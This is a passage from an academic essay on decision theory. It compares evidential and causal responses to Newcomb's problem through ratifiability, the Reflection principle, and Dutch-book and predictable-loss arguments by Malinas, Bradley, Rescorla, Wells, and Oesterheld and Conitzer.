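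Suppose she now deliberates in Eells's way. Going looks best, so she becomes more confident that she will go, and therefore more confident that there is popcorn. By the end she is nearly sure of both. Her act is no longer evidence about the popcorn, and going is the better choice on both the causal and the evidential calculations. But her only new information about the popcorn comes from watching her own inclinations, and she began with good reason to think there was none.

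An evidentialist could reply that the agent should notice that a calculation, not a signal on the screen, is drawing her to the lobby, and so should stop treating her inclination as evidence. This reply helps only if the probabilities come from the subliminal signal, and Sobel points out that they could have other sources. For example, the manager might be a very good predictor who stocks only as much popcorn as will sell.

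Sobel's objection doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem because, once the agent's act is no longer evidence, two-boxing is better by $1,000 even if deliberation has left her credence in M too high or too low. Such an error does matter in the Popcorn Problem, where going is better if there is popcorn and worse if there isn't. Eells's defence may therefore support two-boxing in Newcomb's problem without making evidential decision theory agree with causal decision theory in general.

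### Ratifiable acts

In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey separates deciding on an act from performing it. An act is ratifiable if, supposing you have finally decided on it, performing it looks at least as good as performing any alternative. Jeffrey sums up the rule as "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

Suppose the predictor forecasts what the agent will decide. Her credence in M is 0.9 if she has decided on one box and 0.1 if she has decided on both. Neither credence changes if she imagines acting against her decision.

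| | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| After deciding on one box | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| After deciding on both boxes | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Two-boxing is ratifiable but one-boxing is not, because an agent who had decided to take one box would expect to do better by taking both. Taking one box is still the most valuable decision, so Jeffrey's rule revises evidential decision theory, whereas Eells meant to leave the theory unchanged.

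The comparison requires some chance that the agent will decide on one act and perform another. Changing her mind doesn't count, since the decision is supposed to be final. Jeffrey's examples of possible causes include a stroke and, for a prisoner who has decided not to confess, a secret dose of a truth drug.

Bas van Fraassen saw that these slips could cause trouble. He imagined two prisoners who think alike and are also prone to the same slips, so that whatever stopped one from carrying out his decision would probably stop the other too. In Newcomb's problem, the equivalent is a predictor who forecasts the act itself, slips included. If the agent has decided on one box but imagines taking both, her credence in M falls to 0.1. So taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000 whatever she has decided, which makes one-boxing ratifiable and two-boxing unratifiable.

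Sobel doubts that two prisoners would often suffer strokes together, though he thinks the mere possibility is enough to refute Jeffrey's rule. The objection is more natural in Newcomb's problem, since in the usual story the predictor forecasts which boxes the agent will take. Sobel also argues against the rule using the Popcorn Problem, where going to the lobby is ratifiable but staying seated is not. If the agent had decided to stay and then found herself going, she would take this as a sign that the signal was at work. But if she had decided to go, a stroke on the way would be no evidence about popcorn.

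In 1981 Jeffrey believed that ratifiability solved these problems, but by the time his new edition appeared he had conceded, with an "alas!", that it did not solve all of them. James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, doesn't find Jeffrey's worries compelling, but he argues that valid ratificationist arguments presuppose causal decision theory.

The table above gives some support to Joyce's claim. To get $901,000, we have to keep the agent's credence in M at 0.9 while she imagines taking both boxes. A causal theorist has a simple reason to do this, since taking both boxes can't remove the million. An evidentialist has to hope that the agent's credence stays at 0.9, and van Fraassen's case shows that it might not. Skyrms makes the causal element explicit by defining an act as ratifiable if it has the highest *causal* expected utility on the supposition that the agent performs it. This definition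 requires a prior distinction between her acts and the states she can't influence, and as he observes, anyone who has drawn that distinction can use causal expected utility directly.

Jeffrey later questioned whether Newcomb problems are decisions at all. In his chapter *Decision*, he argues that when someone really faces a decision, her credences conditional on each act stay fixed while she makes up her mind. These credences change for a smoker who believes in the gene. In his example, her credence that she will get cancer is initially about 0.093 if she continues to smoke and 0.025 if she quits. Both figures would become 0.2 if she were certain that she had the bad version of the gene, and 0.01 if she were certain that she had the good version. Continuing would look better to her either way, since she enjoys it. But Jeffrey thinks that she is trying to discover which way her genes incline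 her, which isn't the same as choosing.

He treats Newcomb's problem similarly, imagining that the agent and the predictor each draw a ticket from the same urn. The tickets are marked "1" or "2", in unknown proportions. If every proportion is equally likely, the agent's credence in M is 2/3 given one box and 1/3 given both. The gap between these credences narrows as she becomes surer of the proportion, and it is down to 0.001 when she is about 99.9% sure of her own choice. After that she prefers both boxes, even if she has become nearly certain that she will take one.

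Joyce, by contrast, thinks such agents do make decisions. In his view, an agent's beliefs about what she is about to do are so closely tied to the causes of her doing it that she can create evidence strong enough to outweigh the earlier correlations. He concludes that she is free to choose and that Newcomb problems are real counterexamples to evidential decision theory.

### How Malinas's argument compares

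Malinas may not have had either proposal in mind, but comparing them with his argument helps show what his second premise requires.

| | What the agent must know | When she must know it | What is wrong with one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eells | Her own beliefs and desires | Before she chooses | Two-boxing has the higher evidential value |
| Jeffrey | The credences she would have after each decision | While deliberating | After deciding on one box, she would rather take both |
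| Malinas | The credences she will have when she acts | While deliberating | Her credences violate Reflection and expose her to a Dutch book |

Eells and Jeffrey don't need a Dutch book, because each tries to show that one-boxing is the worse choice by the agent's own valuation. Malinas's mismatch between deliberation and action seems to require something like Eells's claim that the act is uninformative by the time the agent chooses. Otherwise a one-boxer can act, as Ada did, with the same credence she used in deliberating.

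Frank Ramsey claimed more generally that an agent's present choice is never evidence, for her, about the past. Schwarz notes in *A dutch book against CDT?* that some philosophers think deliberating agents should regard their acts in this way. Ahmed rejects Ramsey's claim, and one of his examples, which Weirich describes, shows why it is hard to accept. Alice is confident that her choices are free but also determined by the past. She can take either of two bets on whether past events would cause her to take the second. The first wins $10 if they would and loses $1 if they wouldn't, while the second wins $1 if they would and loses $10 if they wouldn't. However well Alice knows her own motives, taking the second bet is excellent evidence that past events caused her to take it. Causal decision theory recommends the first bet, which is $9 better whatever the past was like, and it can do so without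 denying that her choice is evidence.

Suppose, though, that Malinas is right that the act becomes uninformative. If the agent's credences changed because she learned her motives and conditionalised, as Bea did, she has not violated Reflection. If she then follows evidential decision theory with her new credences, she will take both boxes, because doing so is now worth $1,000 more than taking one. She will take one box only if she made up her mind earlier and did not recalculate. That would be a mistake by her own standards, but it would cost her only $1,000.

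## Whether a Dutch book would take the one-boxer's winnings

According to Malinas's last two premises, a bookmaker can use a Dutch book to take back what one-boxers have won. His abstract gives no bets, so the ones below are a reconstruction. The bettor is Cora, a one-boxer. While she deliberates, her credence in M, the claim that the million is there, is 0.9 given that she takes one box and 0.1 given that she takes both. After either act, her credence in M will be 0.5.

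### The bets and their stakes

Before Cora chooses, the bookmaker sells her a ticket for $0.90 that pays $1 if M is true, and agrees to refund her if she takes both boxes. Cora also sells the bookmaker a ticket of the same kind for $0.10, and agrees to refund it if she takes one box. Both prices match her conditional credences, so she thinks they are fair. Her choice cancels one of the deals. The bookmaker then offers to close the other at $0.50, which she also thinks is fair because her credence in M is now 0.5.

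| Cora's act | Before the choice | After the choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | Buys a ticket for $0.90 | Sells it for $0.50 | −$0.40 |
| Takes both | Sells a ticket for $0.10 | Buys it back for $0.50 | −$0.40 |

Cora loses $0.40 whether or not the million is there. The two early deals amount to a single bet, at $0.90, that the predictor has forecast her choice correctly. She buys this bet when she is 90% confident in the predictor and sells it when she is 50% confident.

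To take $1,000,000 from Cora in this way, the bookmaker would need tickets that pay $2.5 million. She would have to pay $2.25 million for the first ticket before opening a box, and few people could borrow that much against a 90% chance of winning $1 million. The bookmaker can't reach the same total by repeating small bets, because Cora's credence drops only once.

Even at these stakes, the bets don't remove the advantage of one-boxing. People who share Cora's credences lose the same amount whichever act they choose:

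| | Average without the bets | Average with the bets |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | $900,000 | −$100,000 |
| Two-boxers | $101,000 | −$899,000 |

Even after losing to the bookmaker, one-boxers are $799,000 better off than two-boxers. Malinas needs bets that cost one-boxers more. If the bookmaker offered only the first ticket, two-boxers would get a refund and lose nothing. But the bookmaker could just as easily offer only the second deal, and then only two-boxers would lose money. Either way, the loss comes from a fault in Cora's credences that both one-boxers and two-boxers can have.

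A one-boxer without that fault avoids the Dutch book. Ada, who conditionalises on her act, has credence 0.9 in M after taking one box, so she won't sell her ticket for less than $0.90. If she takes both boxes, her credence in M is 0.1, and she won't pay more than $0.10 to close the other deal. At those prices she breaks even.

### Whether a sure loss shows irrationality

David Christensen doubted that a loss of this kind would count against one-boxers, even if some of them are like Cora. Any two people with different credences will bet against each other, and a bookmaker who arranges the bet for a small fee makes a certain profit, yet nobody concludes that either person is irrational. Christensen thought the same might be true of one person whose credences differ at two times.

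Bradley (2024), in *How to lose your memory without losing your money*, illustrates the argument with someone whose credence that Monday will be cloudy rises from 0.5 on Sunday to 0.9 on Monday. On Sunday she pays £5 for a ticket that returns £10 if it isn't cloudy. On Monday she pays £9 for one that returns £11 if it is cloudy. She loses £3 if it is cloudy and £4 if it isn't, although she has only looked at the sky between the two bets.

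Bradley replies that an ordinary learner is safe from a bookmaker who knows no more than she does. On Sunday neither knows which way her credence will move, so the bookmaker doesn't know which side of the first bet to offer. If the learner knew that she would later be offered and accept a bet on clouds at those odds, she could infer that her credence would rise, and would raise it at once. A forgetful person can protect herself in the same way by deferring to her better-informed earlier self. Bradley concludes that a person who knows the terms of all the bets can be Dutch-booked only if neither her earlier nor her later self defers to the other.

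Cora meets this condition. Before she acts, she thinks her later confidence in the predictor will be too low. Afterwards, she sticks to a credence of 0.5. The bookmaker needs no private information, because Cora knows in advance which way her credence will move.

The one-boxer can still avoid the $0.40 loss if the bookmaker makes the closing offer only to people who took the early deals. She foresees the loss, so she should refuse those deals. But if the offer to trade at $0.50 will come anyway, refusing doesn't help. She already expects that after taking one box she will sell for $0.50 a ticket she now values at $0.90, and buying it beforehand at a fair price doesn't increase her expected loss.

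Bradley doesn't think every such failure is irrational. Someone might reasonably but wrongly expect a change in her opinions to come from an irrational conversion, and so refuse to defer to a later self who has learned something. He suggests more tentatively that rational people will be coherent over time if they are certain that only learning and forgetting will change their credences. Cora learns which act she has chosen and forgets nothing, so if she is certain of this in advance, his suggestion counts against her.

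Rescorla instead disputes the claim that people who violate Reflection face a sure loss. In van Fraassen's Dutch book, the bookmaker makes the second offer only if the agent's later credence has a particular value. A bookmaker who misjudges that credence may fail to make the offer, leaving the agent with a profit on the earlier bets. Assuming that the agent can report her credence accurately doesn't help, because people misjudge their own minds. Rescorla's example is a defence attorney who is confident that his client is guilty but has convinced himself that he isn't confident.

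Rescorla counts a loss as sure only if the agent loses in every outcome that is possible from her point of view, including those where she or the bookmaker is mistaken about her credences. He considers agents who become certain of one item on a list of possible discoveries, whether or not that item is true. If such an agent obeys the probability axioms and conditionalises, nobody can inflict a sure loss on her, even if she violates Reflection.

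That undermines part of Malinas's third premise, since a violation of Reflection is no longer enough for a Dutch book. But Cora can still be Dutch booked, because Rescorla also shows that any agent who follows a rule other than conditionalising can be, and Cora doesn't conditionalise on her act. Her bets depend on what she does, which the bookmaker can usually see. If they might both be wrong about that, the bookmaker can offer to close both deals, with each offer lapsing if the deal it closes was void, and she will still lose $0.40.

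Zollman and Dorst compare three kinds of Dutch book. In the first, the agent posts prices. In the second, the bookmaker adapts each offer to her earlier responses, and in the third, the bookmaker fixes every offer in advance. An agent who violates Reflection can lose in all three if she always knows her own credences, but she can be safe from the third kind if she is unsure of them. The bookmaker can fix all of Cora's bets in advance, so she loses even under the rules most favorable to the agent.

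Van Fraassen (2023), in *Reflection and conditionalization*, defends some of the principles that Rescorla rejects. He treats coherence and policies for updating as answers to practical requirements, but accepts that Rescorla's results are valuable where formal epistemology borders on theories of cognition. This dispute matters little to a one-boxer, because she can conditionalise, and then neither philosopher can construct a Dutch book against her.

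### Predictable losses for evidential agents

Someone who controls what Ada learns can still get money from her. In the exercise discussed earlier, the predictor threatens to show the agent what is in the opaque box unless she pays $100,000. Wells calculates in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that an evidential agent would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking. At that price, she would expect to leave with $101,000, the same as a two-boxer.

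Wells's case comes closer to Malinas's conclusion than Cora's bets do, since it takes a one-boxer's whole advantage over a two-boxer even though her credences are coherent. But the loss isn't guaranteed, and she would refuse to pay any more, so she never expects to end up poorer than a two-boxer. Wells doesn't use the case as an argument against evidential decision theory, partly because evidential agents who pay a smaller fee remain richer on average than causal agents.

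He wants a case where evidential agents do worse even though everyone has the same opportunities. In his Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Buying it only makes her $3,000 poorer.

After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts what the agent will do and sets a light. The predictor turns the light on if the box contains the check and the forecast is that she will take it for free. It turns the light off if the box contains the invoice and the forecast is that she will buy. Otherwise, it tosses another coin to set the light. The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

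Suppose that the predictor never errs. If the light is on and the agent buys, the box must contain the check, because the predictor always turns the light off for a buyer with an invoice. If the light is on and she takes the box for free, there is a 1/3 chance that it contains the invoice. Similar reasoning for the case where the light is off completes the table of evidential values:

| | Light on | Light off |
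|---|---|---|
| Buy the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

Whatever the light shows, buying is better news by about $333. Wells shows that buying is also better news when the predictor is 99% accurate. Before an evidential agent looks, however, her act is no evidence about what is in the box, so taking it for free is worth $1,000 and buying it is worth −$2,000. She can therefore foresee that if she looks, she will buy the box, which she now hopes not to do. She pays $2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent keeps the $2,000, ignores the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

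The evidential agent ends up $2,000 behind however the coin lands. This isn't a Dutch book, because half the time she still finishes with a profit of $4,000. She would also have to play about 400 rounds to lose the $799,000 by which one-boxers lead in Newcomb's problem. Her credences don't violate Reflection either, since she conditionalises on the light. Her ranking of the two acts changes, just as one-boxers' rankings change when they learn what is in the opaque box. Wells's case thus supports Malinas's suspicion that one-boxers can lose money because their point of view changes, but his argument needs the change to be in their credences rather than in their ranking of the acts.

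An evidentialist might reply that the agent loses money because she can't commit herself. If she could, she would bind herself to look at the light and then take the box for free, and she would do as well as a causal agent. Wells answers that causal agents in his case can't bind themselves either, so this inability doesn't explain why only evidential agents lose money.

Arif Ahmed has a different reply, which Weatherson (2024) discusses in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?* Ahmed argues that comparing the two agents' fortunes is unfair because they face different situations when they decide whether to pay. One expects to follow evidential decision theory later, and the other expects to follow causal decision theory. This is a reasonable point about the fee, since even a causal agent would pay it if she expected to become an evidentialist before the second choice.

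Weatherson responds that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer thinks she is probably facing a million and the two-boxer thinks she is probably facing an empty box. Similarly, the one-boxer in Gallow's dialogue says that a comparison is fair only if both people have the same options, evidence and values, and the same credences about what they will do. A convinced one-boxer and a convinced two-boxer don't meet this condition. So an evidentialist can use Ahmed's reply against Wells only if she stops asking two-boxers why they aren't rich.

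Weatherson adds a signalling game that avoids Ahmed's complaint. In it, an evidential agent averages 42 units of value and a follower of Gallow's version of causal decision theory averages 127. Reducing one payoff from 400 to below 60 reverses the result without changing what either agent does, so he doesn't conclude that evidential decision theory is false. He thinks such comparisons prove too much, whichever side they favour.

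### A Dutch book against two-boxers

Causal agents face predictable losses too. In a scenario by Oesterheld and Conitzer, a seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. A predictor that is right 75% of the time has put $3 in each box it expected him not to buy. Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so he should expect to lose $0.25, and an evidential agent therefore buys nothing.

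A causal agent reasons that the predictor has left at most one box empty. His credences that the boxes are full must therefore add up to at least 1, so his credence is 0.5 or more for at least one box. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him and costs $1, so he buys it. As soon as he does, he thinks it is probably empty.

To turn this into a dynamic Dutch book, suppose the predictor made its forecast on Sunday and the sale is on Tuesday. On Monday the seller offers to call the sale off for $0.20. The buyer knows he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays, which guarantees a loss of $0.20. Like Wells's evidential agent, he is paying to prevent a choice he foresees and would rather not make. He could have declined both offers and lost nothing, so he can't use Lewis's excuse that the predictor had reserved the riches for other people.

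A causalist might reply that a person can often reasonably see a choice differently at different times. Before the predictor makes its forecast in Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer would pay to commit herself to one box, because the commitment could affect the forecast. Afterwards she would take both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this defence for Newcomb's problem but deny that it works here, because the forecast was already in place on Monday and nothing happens before Tuesday to justify a change of view.

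The buyer could also toss a coin to choose a box. If the predictor can't foresee how it lands, the buyer has an even chance of finding $3 and expects to gain $0.50. But the seller could watch for coin tosses and empty both boxes on seeing one.

Schwarz answers a Dutch book of Ahmed's with a more general defence. In Ahmed's case, pressing a button costs the agent $1 if the predictor foresaw it and pays her $1 if not. She can then bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. If she presses and then bets, she loses $0.50 either way. Causal decision theory seems to recommend doing both to an agent who initially thinks the predictor has probably foreseen her pressing.

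Schwarz replies that she shouldn't act on her starting credences. As she becomes convinced that she won't press, she becomes convinced that the predictor foresaw this, and she then expects to win $0.50 from the bet. Not pressing is a stable decision and the best one available, so she avoids the loss.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer has no stable decision. If he becomes sure that he will decline, he thinks that both boxes are probably full and wants to buy one. If he becomes sure that he will buy a particular box, he wants the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a different solution, in which he gives up precise credences about where the money is. He could consider several probability assignments and judge each option by the assignment on which it does worst. Each box is probably empty on one of them, so he buys neither and has no reason to pay on Monday. He can still take both boxes in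 Newcomb's problem, where doing so is worth $1,000 more on every assignment.
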